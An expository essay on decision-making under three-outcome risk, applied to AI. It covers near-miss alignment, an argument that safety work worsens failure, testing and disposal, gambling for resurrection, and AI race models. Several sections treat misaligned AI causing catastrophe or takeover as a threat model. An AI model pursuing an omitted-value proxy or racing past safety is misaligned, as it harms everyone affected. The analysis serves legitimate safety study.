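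The outcome depends heavily on how low beauty can fall. If it could fall to −5 instead of stopping at 0, the AI would push the total down to about −0.7 from either starting point. Neth therefore criticises Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own condition, which shows that maximising the proxy would do great harm if an omitted feature could fall far enough, but not that any feature can.

Both conditions compare the result with other worlds people could have had, and not with an alien AI. In this example a near miss can't be worse than an alien AI, because happiness and beauty are each good in themselves and an alien AI has no reason to preserve either. For a near miss to be worse, one feature has to determine whether another is good or bad. Suppose the value of a future is the number of people multiplied by the quality of their lives, on a scale from −1 to +1. A paperclip AI leaves nobody alive,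 for a value of zero. An AI that maximises only the number of people lets quality fall to −1 if that saves resources, and each extra person makes the future worse. (Neth's result about omitted features still applies, since it requires only that the proxy rise with every feature it includes.)

What an AI's goals leave out matters more than how much they leave out. A nearly aligned AI is worse than extinction if its goals include keeping people alive but omit what makes their lives worth living. An AI that cared about the quality of lives but not whether there were any might leave an empty universe. The model doesn't show which kind of omission real training is likely to produce. Its results concern only the long run, so they don't show how soon the harm would begin.

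### The argument that safety work makes failure worse

Safety work might also do harm without bringing an AI's goals any closer to human ones. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would let her climb higher before falling, and she may then die instead of breaking a few bones.

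They apply the same reasoning to AI, where they count as a failure an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument has four premises:

1. *Certain failure*: a safety failure will happen at some point.
2. *Getting worse*: the more powerful one expects an AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison*: safety work raises the expected power of the AI at its first failure.
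4. *Common decency*: people shouldn't do something they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, people shouldn't do safety work. The argument allows for uncertainty about how bad each failure would be and how much safety work delays it, but it assumes that failure is certain. In effect, it is a bet with three outcomes from which full success has been removed, leaving only partial success and failure. Safety work can achieve only partial success, by delaying the failure, and a delayed failure is worse than a prompt one.

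A simple model shows how much depends on that certainty. Suppose an AI has the same chance of failing each year, and its first failure does 1 unit of damage if it happens in the first year, 2 if it happens in the second, and so on. Safety work lowers that yearly chance. In the third column the danger ends after ten years, perhaps because researchers have solved the problem, and in the last column it never ends.

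| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of failure within ten years | Average damage if the danger ends after ten years | Average damage if it never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 89% | 3.4 | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 3.0 | 10 |
| 5% | 40% | 2.0 | 20 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.5 | 100 |

If the danger never ends, as in the situation Cappelen and colleagues describe, failure is certain however good the safety work is, and every improvement raises the average damage. If the danger ends after ten years, mediocre safety work still does harm, but better work prevents most of the damage. A small improvement makes things worse only while the chance of failure over the ten years is above about 85%.

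Faster growth in damage strengthens the argument. If the damage doubled each year instead, small safety improvements would increase the average damage until the overall chance of failure fell to about 70%. The yearly chance would have to fall from 50% to about 0.5% for the average damage to return to its starting level. However, these figures leave out the benefits of a powerful AI that never fails, and including them would favour safety work. The argument counts against safety work in general only if failure is close to certain. If failure is merely likely, whether safety work is worthwhile depends on how fast the damage grows and how much success is worth.

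Cappelen and colleagues discuss three classes of reply. The first, *optimism*, denies that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that all safety measures depend on fallible people, rules and devices, which limits how reliable they can be. Safety is also harder to achieve than destruction because it requires precision, much as hitting the bullseye is harder than hitting the dartboard. And even if safety and danger are evenly matched on average, danger has to exceed safety only once for failure to occur. These are good reasons to expect failure in the long run, but weaker reasons to expect it within a limited period. The table shows how much that difference matters.

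*Mitigation* means reducing the harm a failure does, like a net under the climber, and it targets the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs, but they doubt that any mitigation would be strong enough for the worst failures. They add that mitigation may spread failures out over time, which raises the expected damage if damage grows steeply. For instance, if the damage equals the square of the year, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage, but one that is equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9 does 41 on average. They accept, however, that handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall, could be a great idea. Much safety work may resemble handles more than chalk. For example, a method for reading an AI's internal workings could make people willing to build stronger systems but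 also help them notice trouble early.

Cappelen and colleagues use the name *holism* for replies that look beyond the first failure. One version holds that people learn from a serious accident, and another that AI will do enough good to outweigh a final disaster. They argue against the first that learning is too slow and its lessons too hard to apply, and against the second that the good effects are too speculative to gamble on. A third version starts from an example in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Somebody can save only the village. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first attack much worse by shifting it to the town.

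The example shows that the size of the first failure can be a poor guide to the total harm. Refusing the chalk helps only if an early fall ends the climb or makes later falls less likely. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Leaving the city aside, letting the village burn would kill fewer people on average if it gave the town more than about a 7% chance of escaping. So the case against safety work depends on governments and companies heeding small AI accidents as warnings. Cappelen and colleagues also say that complete confidence in an AI Armageddon is unwarranted, because a superintelligent AI might ignore humanity as people mostly ignore ants. That doesn't contradict their first premise, since 10,000 deaths fall far short of Armageddon, but it makes it harder to assume that a later failure would be the worst imaginable.

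On a forum page about the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader called its argument an excellent point and said that alignment methods the reader had proposed were vulnerable to it. Another asked whether the argument assumed its conclusion. A third objected that the main safety measure people advocate is to pause or halt development. The third premise doesn't apply to a pause, because a pause stops development. Cappelen and colleagues may agree, since they list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies their argument might support.

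*Defending Alignment* (Svarc 2025) objects that *AI Survival Stories*, a related paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, hasn't shown that extremely powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with humanity. They reply that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Conflicting goals would make failure more likely, but they are far from enough to support the climbing argument.

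### Whether to build such a system at all

Most of these arguments assume that somebody will build powerful AI. A developer who could prevent that by holding back has a third option, life without superintelligent AI, that is better than both extinction and a near miss. Suppose extinction is worth 0, life without superintelligent AI 50, an aligned AI 100 and a near miss −200. The table gives the break-even probability of full success under these values. The middle column is for an ordinary technology, where failures other than near misses leave the world as it was, and ignores the cost of the attempt.

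| Share of misses that are near misses | If other misses change nothing | If other misses mean extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any chance will do | 50% |
| One in a hundred | 4.8% | 51% |
| One in ten | 33% | 58% |
| Half | 71% | 75% |
| All | 83% | 83% |

For the ordinary technology, the required chance of success depends almost entirely on how common near misses are. For an AI that kills everyone if it fails outright, the required chance is already 50% with no near misses, and one near miss in a hundred adds only one percentage point. A developer who can choose not to build can therefore conclude that the bet is poor without settling whether near misses are worse than extinction. That question matters more to alignment researchers who expect others to build the system anyway, because extinction is already their baseline.

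The 50% comes from valuing life without superintelligent AI at half of what an aligned AI would bring. In Bostrom's figures, success is worth 35 times as much as never launching, so the required chance of success is far lower, and the share of near misses again matters a good deal.

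## When testing, stopping or undoing removes the bad outcome

With free disposal, a partial success has the same payoff as a failure, which raises the expected value of the running bet from +3 to +23 and lowers its break-even probability from 27.8% to 9.1%. The developer benefits only if it can both recognise a partial success and discard it.

### Why economists usually assume that payoffs rise

Economists who study financial contracts usually rule out payoffs that fall as results improve, partly because output could be disposed of. The assumption goes back to *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices* (Innes, 1990). In the model, an investor pays for a project, an entrepreneur carries it out, and a contract divides the output between them. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) explain in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* that if neither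 party can lose more than the project yields, the cheapest way to motivate the entrepreneur is a "live-or-die" contract. The investor takes everything if output is below a threshold, and the entrepreneur takes everything if it is above.

Suppose the threshold is 100. The investor gets 99 from an output of 99 and nothing from an output of 101. An investor who expects 101 therefore gains by destroying 2 units. An entrepreneur who has produced only 99 can secretly borrow 2, report 101, keep all 101, repay the loan and end up with 99 instead of nothing.

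Innes therefore required that neither party's share fall as output rises. Under that rule, if neither party minds risk, the best contract is ordinary debt, in which the investor takes all the output up to a fixed sum and the entrepreneur keeps the rest. Dewatripont, Legros and Matthews (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Capital Structure Dynamics*, treat the rule as a consequence of what people can do in secret, such as sabotage or hidden borrowing, rather than as a claim about what they value.

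If a developer can lower a result without any other loss, for example by destroying output, they receive the best payoff available at that result or any lower one. Their payoff can then level off as results improve, but it can't drop. So if partial success is worse than failure, the developer must be unable to turn partial success into failure this way.

The entrepreneur's hidden loan has a more worrying counterpart in technology. A team that earns its bonus only for full success has a reason to present a partial success as a full one, and so to hide the result its employer most needs to discard.

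How much of a drop in payoff remains depends on how far people can manipulate results. Koufopoulos, Kozhan and Trigilia (2019), in *Optimal Security Design under Asymmetric Information and Profit Manipulation*, imagine a firm that earns $10, $20 or $30 and whose owner can secretly borrow up to $15. An owner with $20 can claim to have $30 to collect a bonus, but an owner with $10 can't. The bonus therefore still separates the worst result from the others, and investors allow for the cheating when they set their price. Koufopoulos and his coauthors find that contracts with such bonuses are often better than plain debt, even though the investor's payoff falls where the bonus begins.

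### What stops a developer from discarding a partial success

Free disposal can break down in several ways:

- The developer can't tell the result from full success. A leaky vaccine keeps the people who receive it well, just as a sterilising one does.
- Its effects are irreversible. Nobody can recall gall flies that have spread across a continent.
- Other people have seen it, as rivals see a nuclear programme, and they may go on acting on what they saw after it has closed.
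- Its owners refuse to give it up, because it earns them money or because they think another year's work will finish it.

Disposing of a partial success may also be possible but add to the loss. Operators of large power plants sometimes pay customers to take electricity because shutting the plant down would cost more. If discarding a partial success loses *d* points on top of the 10 already lost, the running bet is worth 23 − 0.4*d*. The developer should discard it if *d* is below 50. Above that, keeping it loses fewer points, and the bet is worth +3 again.

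Undoing a result after release works similarly. If withdrawing the product undoes a share *u* of the extra 50 points of harm, the bet is worth 3 + 20*u*, so undoing half of that harm adds 10 points.

### Testing before use

A developer who tests a product before releasing it can discard whatever fails the test, and anything discarded counts as a failure. Suppose the test catches 80% of partial successes but also wrongly rejects 10% of full successes. Failures don't need to be tested, because they produce no working product.

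| Result | Probability | Payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success, put to use | 27% | +100 | +27.0 |
| Full success, discarded by mistake | 3% | −10 | −0.3 |
| Failure | 30% | −10 | −3.0 |
| Partial success, discarded | 32% | −10 | −3.2 |
| Partial success, put to use | 8% | −60 | −4.8 |
| Expected value | | | +15.7 |

The test is worth 12.7 points, the difference between 15.7 and 3, so the developer should be willing to give up to that many points for it. The test also lowers the break-even probability from 27.8% to 15%.

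For other error rates, let *c* be the share of partial successes that the test catches and *r* the share of full successes that it rejects. The bet is worth 3 + 20*c* − 33*r*:

| Partial successes caught | No full successes rejected | 10% rejected | 30% rejected | 50% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +13.0 | +9.7 | +3.1 | −3.5 |
| 80% | +19.0 | +15.7 | +9.1 | +2.5 |
| 95% | +22.0 | +18.7 | +12.1 | +5.5 |
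| 100% | +23.0 | +19.7 | +13.1 | +6.5 |

Rejecting a full success loses 110 points, while missing a partial success loses 50. Making the test stricter helps only if it catches at least 1.65 more percentage points of partial successes for each extra percentage point of full successes it rejects. The test in the top right-hand corner rejects half of everything at random, and using it turns a slightly good bet into a bad one.

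More testing of the same quality may add little. If the developer runs a second, independent test and discards anything that fails either one, the tests catch 96% of partial successes but also reject 19% of full successes. The value of the bet rises only from 15.7 to 15.9. Running three independent tests and following the majority result raises it to 20.0, but this gain disappears if all three tests miss the same flaw.

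A test is useful only if its result can change what the developer does. With these payoffs, a working product is worth using if its chance of being a full success is above 31.25%, because the expected payoff, with 100 for full success and −60 for partial success, then exceeds the −10 from discarding it. That chance is 43% before any test, 77% after a pass and 9% after a rejection, so the developer uses products that pass and discards those that are rejected. Chaigneau and coauthors reach a related conclusion about pay. If a manager will get zero after a catastrophe whether the cause was bad luck or laziness, the firm gains nothing by finding out which it was, so in their model information is worth most when results are middling.

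Testing can also make a bad bet worth taking. With a 20% chance of full success, 50% of partial success and 30% of failure, the attempt has an expected value of −13 without a test and +4.8 with the first test described.

### Who designs the test

The people who understand a new technology well enough to test it are often the ones who want it to pass. *Moral Hazard in Experiment Design* (Bolton, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in a model where a venture capitalist pays for an entrepreneur's early experiment and, if the idea passes, for full development. The investor sees whether the idea passes but can't judge how demanding the experiment was. Both hold the same beliefs about the idea, and the entrepreneur neither shirks nor steals.

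Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. The experiment costs 2 and development costs 30. Developing the idea untested would lose 10 on average. If every good idea passes, the investor's expected gain depends on how many bad ones do:

| Bad ideas that pass | Investor's expected gain |
|---|---|
| None | +12.0 |
| 20% | +7.2 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | −7.2 |

The entrepreneur enjoys the work and doesn't pay the 30, so they always want the idea to pass, even if it is bad. The investor therefore expects them to choose the most lenient experiment available, and refuses to fund the venture if more than half of bad ideas would pass it, even though a stricter experiment would have made the venture worth funding.

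Giving the entrepreneur a bigger share of the profits doesn't usually help, since those profits come only if the idea passes the test. It can help when the same improvement makes a test better at both passing good ideas and failing bad ones, as a sharper camera might. Bolton and colleagues' other remedy is to pay the entrepreneur for a failed test exactly what continuing would have been worth to them. If the payment is lower, the entrepreneur still prefers lenient tests, and if it is higher, they gain by designing a test that good ideas fail.

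They cite research on drug development that fits their account. Start-ups are more likely than mature companies to move a drug from the first phase of human trials to the second, but their drugs then tend to do worse. This is some evidence for the account, but start-ups also differ from large firms in what they work on and how much they need good news.

In the model, which has only two outcomes, a bad idea that passes the test wastes the development money but does no further harm. A lenient test is more dangerous in a bet with three outcomes. If the test passes every full success but catches only a fifth of partial ones, the bet in the running example is worth 7, compared with 23 for a perfect test, and a partial success gets into use about one time in three.

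### Working in stages and waiting

A developer may be able to learn how a project will end before paying for all of it. Venture capitalists commonly invest in rounds for this reason and can refuse to fund the next one. Suppose the example project's cost of 10 is split into 4 for a pilot and 6 for the rest. If the pilot shows which of the three outcomes will occur, the developer continues only when it is full success, and the attempt is worth 30 − 0.7 × 4 = 27.2. That is 4.2 points more than if the developer learned the outcome only at the end.

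A pilot that shows only whether anything works is much less useful. It saves 6 points in the 30% of cases that would have failed, which raises the bet's expected value from 3 to 4.8.

A working prototype can also be bad news. The bet with a 20% chance of full success, 50% of partial success and 30% of failure is worth −13 at the start. Once a prototype works, failure is impossible and the chance of full success rises to 29%, but the bet's value falls to −14.3 because partial success has also become more likely. A developer who can't distinguish full from partial success should stop there and lose only the 4 points already spent on the prototype, even though a working prototype would be a reason to continue an ordinary project.

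Stopping between stages and delaying the start are both *real options*, meaning rights to make a decision later, when more information is available. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Making an irreversible investment gives up the option to wait, so a positive expected value doesn't justify starting now unless it exceeds the value of that option.

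Suppose the chance of full success is either 10% or 50%, with equal probability, and the developer can learn which by waiting. As before, four in seven attempts that fall short of full success end in partial success. The attempt is worth −24.7 if the chance is 10% and +30.7 if it is 50%, so starting now is worth the average, 3. A developer who waits, and goes ahead only if the chance is 50%, can expect 15.4. The gain of 12.4 comes entirely from not making the attempt when the chance is 10%.

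A developer with free disposal would gain nothing from the same wait, because they would go ahead whatever they learned. A miss would mean a loss of only 10, so the attempt would be worth +1 even with a 10% chance of full success. A good test and a long wait can therefore partly substitute for each other.

### When results arrive late

Staging and waiting both depend on information arriving in time. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, model research in which each result appears only after a fixed lag. They give a median of 7.3 years from a drug's first human trial to its approval, and note that space missions often take over two decades to yield results.

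In their model, an investment costs *α* per unit. If the technology works, success arrives at a rate *λ* per unit invested, and pays 1 after a lag of *Δ* years. With a yearly discount rate *r*, someone investing alone should do so only if the chance that the technology works is above

(*α*/*λ*) × e^(*rΔ*)

At a 5% discount rate, a threshold that is 30% with no lag rises to 43% with a lag of 7.3 years and 82% with a lag of 20 years.

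Lags also complicate the decision to stop. Without a lag, a funding agency should invest as much as it can until repeated disappointment lowers its confidence to the threshold, and then stop for good. With a lag, the agency doesn't know whether something it has already paid for is about to succeed, in which case more spending would be wasted. Klein and colleagues find that the agency does best by alternating between periods of falling and rising investment.

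This model has no harmful partial success, so the worst outcome is wasted spending. If partial success is harmful, a delay in seeing results does more damage. A developer who starts one running bet a year and sees each result after five years will have started five before the first result arrives. The chance that at least one of them is a partial success is 92%. Waiting for the answer also reduces the option's value. At a discount rate of 10%, the option worth 15.4 above is worth 9.5 if the answer takes five years, and no more than starting immediately if it takes 17 years.

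### Trying again after a failure

A harmless failure leaves the developer free to make another attempt. If the odds and payoffs stay the same, the value *V* of a project with unlimited retries is the value of one attempt plus a 30% chance of being back at the beginning:

*V* = 3 + 0.3*V*

so *V* = 3/(1 − 0.3), or about 4.3. Retries multiply the value of the bet by 1.43, which is also the average number of attempts. They can't turn a bad bet into a good one, because the multiplier is always positive. A bet worth −5 with the same chance of failure would be worth −7.1 to somebody who kept retrying.

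Retries are much more valuable in combination with a test, because the developer can also start again after discarding a product:

| Test | One attempt | Retries until the developer uses a product |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.0 | +4.3 |
| One test | +15.7 | +44.9 |
| Two tests, discarding anything that fails either | +15.9 | +61.5 |
| Perfect test | +23.0 | +76.7 |

The second test adds almost nothing when the developer has only one attempt, because it rejects so many full successes. With retries it adds nearly 17 points, because a developer who discards a full success by mistake can make another. So a developer with the time and money to start again should use stricter tests than one with only one attempt.

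The chance to retry can turn a project's expected value from negative to positive if the developer learns from failure. Suppose the first attempt has a 25% chance of full success, a 45% chance of partial success and a 30% chance of failure, for an expected value of −5. If the developer learns enough from a failure to raise the chance of full success to 50% and cut the chance of partial success to 20%, the second attempt is worth 35. The project is then worth −5 + 0.3 × 35 = +5.5. But a failure can also be evidence that the idea will never work, as in Klein and colleagues' model, and then the next attempt is worth less than the last.

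### Pressing on from a partial success

Now take a developer who already has a partial success, can't discard it, and could spend more in the hope of finishing the job. Finishing moves the payoff from −60 to +100, a gain of 160. If the chance of completion is *q* and a further attempt that falls short leaves things as they are, the developer should continue when

160 × *q* > extra cost

If continuing lowers the payoff by a further 16 points, a 10% chance of completion is enough to break even. If the developer could instead discard the partial success and end at −10, continuing would have to beat that alternative, which would require a 41% chance of completion.

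The formula does not include past spending, so two developers in the same position should make the same choice even if one has spent a hundred times as much as the other. Continuing a project on this basis can look like the sunk-cost fallacy, but people commit that fallacy when they continue because of what they have already spent.

Counting on further work also changes the value of the original bet. If each further attempt costs 16 and has a 20% chance of completing the project, the developer will need five attempts on average, at a total cost of 80. A partial success then only delays completion and is worth 100 − 80 = +20, not −60, which makes the running bet worth 35. The calculation assumes that the half-finished product does no harm while work continues and that the chance of completion, *q*, stays at 20%. If the developer tries the easiest repairs first and they fail, *q* will fall,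 and the developer should stop once 160*q* is less than the cost of another attempt.

The person estimating *q* is often the one who would have to admit failure. *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* describes an experiment in which senior political and military leaders, and a matched comparison group, played an investment game for real money, framed by a story about war and peace. Fear of losing status made participants more likely to keep putting money into a losing investment, although a sense of power partly offset this effect.

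### Gambling for resurrection

Pressing on is more dangerous when the person who decides doesn't bear the whole loss. Economists and political scientists call this *gambling for resurrection*. Suppose a bank has assets of 95 and owes its depositors 100. If it closes now, the owners get nothing and the deposit insurer pays 5. The owners could instead put everything into a venture with a 20% chance of raising the assets to 120 and an 80% chance of reducing them to 80.

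| | Owners' expected gain | Insurer's expected loss | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close now | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Gamble | 4 | 16 | −12 |

The gamble is bad on average, but the owners gain from it because they have nothing left in the bank to lose. Like the gambler who owes money to the mafia, they face an all-or-nothing payoff. The insurer bears the difference between a small shortfall and a large one.

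American savings and loan associations, which used deposits to fund mortgages, were in this position in the early 1980s. High interest rates had made their old fixed-rate mortgages unprofitable. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, an official history by the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, counts 415 insolvent associations at the end of 1982. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost an estimated $25 billion, about four times the reserves of the fund that insured them. Regulators instead lowered the capital requirement and relaxed the accounting rules, partly because many officials thought the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. By 1985, 705 associations were insolvent, and the crisis eventually cost about $160 billion.

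Gambling doesn't account for the whole increase, since many associations that failed later were still solvent in 1983. But Brewer and Mondschean (1992) report in *Ex ante risk and ex post collapse of S&Ls in the 1980s* that observers blamed the huge cost on regulators' willingness to let insolvent firms stay open and on moral hazard, the temptation to take risks when somebody else will pay for the losses.

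Leaders at war can face the same temptation. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, consider citizens who know less than their leader about whether a war is wise. They can judge the war only by its outcome, so they remove leaders who lose. This discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is losing and would be removed for making peace a reason to fight on when well-informed citizens would stop.

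Goemans and Fey (2008) argue in *Risky but Rational* that leaders may gamble even if everyone is equally well informed. In their model, leaders care only about staying in office, and supporters' loyalty depends on how the war ends. Suppose 200 people decide a leader's fate, and each backs the leader with a probability equal to the country's share of the disputed stakes. A settlement that gives the country 40% leaves the leader with less than a 1% chance of keeping a majority. An even gamble between 20% and 60% gives the country the same share on average but gives the leader about a 50% chance. A leader who could settle for 60% is almost sure to survive, and would halve that chance by gambling between 40% and 80%.

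Goemans and Fey's main case is Germany's decision in early 1917 to let its submarines sink ships without restriction, even though German leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. Goemans and Fey argue that those leaders needed a better peace than the one on offer, and that Britain, though well aware of the submarine danger, wouldn't offer terms good enough to make the gamble unnecessary. The United States entered the war that April, and Germany lost it the following year.

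A leader who is losing a war would have less reason to gamble if he or she had a safe way out, much as an entrepreneur is more willing to run an honest test if a failed test brings a payment. But a leader who could stay in office after losing a war would also have less reason to avoid starting one.

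## How rivals change the calculation

A developer without rivals can keep the status quo by holding back. If somebody else is considering the same bet, a developer who holds back gets whatever the rival's attempt produces, which could be the rival's success or its partial success. (Rivals may also sabotage each other or choose riskier research to win a prize, but the question here is whether to make the attempt at all.)

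### The running bet with two players

Suppose two developers each face the running bet, with a 30% chance of full success, a 30% chance of failure and a 40% chance of partial success. Their results are independent, and each developer's payoff depends on both:

- If either attempt ends in partial success, both developers lose *L*, whatever else happens.
- If only one of them succeeds fully, it gains 100 and the other loses 40.
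- If both succeed fully, each gains 50.
- Unless there is a partial success, a failed attempt also costs its developer 10.

If *L* is 60, as in the original bet, a developer can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −36 |
| Developer attempts | +3 | −30.3 |

The −36 consists of a 30% chance of losing 40 to the rival's success and a 40% chance of losing 60 to its partial success. If both attempt, there is a 64% chance of at least one partial success, which contributes −38.4 to the expected value. The remaining 36% is split equally between four outcomes, worth +50, +100, −50 and −10 to the developer. Together these contribute +8.1, for a total of −30.3.

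Attempting is better than holding back by 3 points if the rival holds back and by 5.7 if it doesn't. So both attempt, and each expects to lose 30.3, although both would be better off if neither tried. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The loss comes from partial success, since with free disposal both would still attempt but each would expect to gain 10.1.

The rival also makes it worth attempting a project with a lower chance of full success. A lone developer needs a 27.8% chance for attempting the project to be as good as holding back. If a rival is attempting the bet above, the developer needs only 22.2%, because holding back then has an expected loss of 36 instead of zero.

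The better choice depends on the size of *L* and on what the rival does. If the rival holds back, attempting is worth 27 − 0.4*L*, which is positive when *L* is below 67.5. If the rival attempts, attempting too is worth 8.1 − 0.64*L* and holding back is worth −12 − 0.4*L*, so attempting is better when *L* is below 83.75. In the table, an outcome is *stable* if neither developer would gain by changing only its own choice.

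| Loss from partial success | Attempt alone | Hold back alone | Both attempt | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +3 | −36 | −30.3 | Both attempt |
| 75 | −3 | −42 | −39.9 | Both attempt, or neither does |
| 90 | −9 | −48 | −49.5 | Neither attempts |

If *L* is below about 12.7, both developers try to develop the technology and both gain from trying, but partial success is then hardly worse than failure. Between about 12.7 and 67.5, both still try, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Between 67.5 and 83.75, each developer wants to do what the other does. At *L* = 75, for example, a developer should try only if it thinks its rival is more than 59% likely to try. Above 83.75, neither tries, whatever it expects the other to do.

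So the worse a partial success would be, the less reason a developer has to compete in this race, because holding back reduces the chance of partial success from 64% to 40%.

### Trading safety for speed

The published models of AI races discussed below have only two technical outcomes, success and catastrophe, so their results don't carry over directly to a bet with three outcomes. Many of them derive from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates that model and builds on it.

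Each team chooses a safety level *s*, which is the probability that, if it wins, it wins safely rather than causing a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Safety takes time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The losers value a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is their *enmity*. If their enmity is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for them as a disaster.

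Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *Δ*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up must choose *s* − *Δ* or lower to win. Its expected payoff would be about *s* − *Δ* from winning and (1 − *e*)*s* from losing, so it prefers to lose as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. The leader therefore sets *s* to *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%.

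For *n* teams, averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk is

1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1))

as long as *μ* is no greater than *e*. These are the risks when *μ* is 0.5:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 83% | 92% |

Extra teams raise the risk because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase when teams know more about their position in the race.

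A worse disaster makes the teams more careful because it lowers enmity, which measures how bad a rival's win is compared with disaster. When enmity is lower, the leader chooses more safety. As in the two-player bet, the world is safer when a team gives up trying to win, since that team would have had to cut safety to get ahead.

### When a shared catastrophe drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which could do all human intellectual work. The AI is aligned with probability *π* and is then worth *V* to whoever deploys it first. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each country *D*. Deploying costs *I*. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

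- Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so a country prefers to lead whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. But leading has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because countries in it deploy even though they expect a loss from doing so.

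Suppose deployment costs 10 and the AI has an even chance of being aligned. These are the values of *V* at which each condition holds:

| Cost of catastrophe to each country | Leading beats following | Leading has a positive payoff | The two countries gain in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 2,020 |

A worse catastrophe widens the suicide region but does not lead anyone to delay. Tan infers that a smaller AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

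The algebra is right, but it assumes that the follower faces the same risk as the leader, which requires a rival who is about to deploy anyway, just as soon and no more safely. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country can avoid the war by not striking. The payoff from waiting is then about zero, so no terms cancel, and with the same numbers a first strike would need a prize of 120 or 1,020.

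In the two-player version of the running bet, each attempt adds its own risk of partial success, so *L* doesn't cancel when we compare joining in with holding back. It would cancel if the two projects shared all their flaws and always ended the same way, because the chance of partial success would then be 40% whether one developer attempted or both did. If the rival attempted, joining in would be worth 12 − 0.4*L* and holding back would be worth −12 − 0.4*L*. Joining in would therefore be better by 24 points, however large *L* was.

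But *L* would still matter to a developer whose rival was holding back. Attempting alone would be worth 27 − 0.4*L*, as before, so mutual restraint would also be stable if *L* were above 67.5. Cancellation explains why a race continues once both sides expect it to, but it doesn't show that they had to start or that they couldn't stop together.

Tan's comparison excludes this possibility by assuming that the rival will accelerate. He reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modeled the choice before a race begins and found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two results are compatible because they are based on different expectations about the rival.

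A country's restraint can also raise the total risk if its rival is less careful. Suppose a country thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 45% chance. It then believes that deploying first reduces the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points. Tan calls the value of this reduction the "saviour premium". If *D* is 100, the premium lowers the value at which the country deploys from 20 to 10. If *D* is 1,000, the country should deploy even an AI with no economic value. Concern about catastrophe then speeds up the race, and at least one country is wrong if each thinks it is the more careful one.

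Whether the cancellation argument applies to the United States and China therefore depends partly on what each would do if the other slowed down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to improve AI safety both on its own and through cooperation, and to avoid provoking a race. If they are right about China, American restraint could lower the total risk, and the catastrophe would not cancel out.

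### How far a race goes

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask how far two firms in that position would develop a risky technology.

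In the model, both firms advance at the same speed until they decide to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While the more advanced firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

A firm that is level with its rival considers how fast its profits would grow if it advanced while the rival stood still. It compares that growth rate with the *hazard*, the rate at which disaster threatens to wipe out those profits. The race can continue while profit growth exceeds the hazard.

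In one example, progress raises the value of the prize at a rate of 30% and the firm's share of it at a rate of 50%, so profits grow at 80% per unit of time. The hazard starts at 20% and reaches 80% after about 3.5 units. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race never goes beyond that point. A firm whose rival had stopped there would want to stop too, so either firm can stop first and count on the other to follow.

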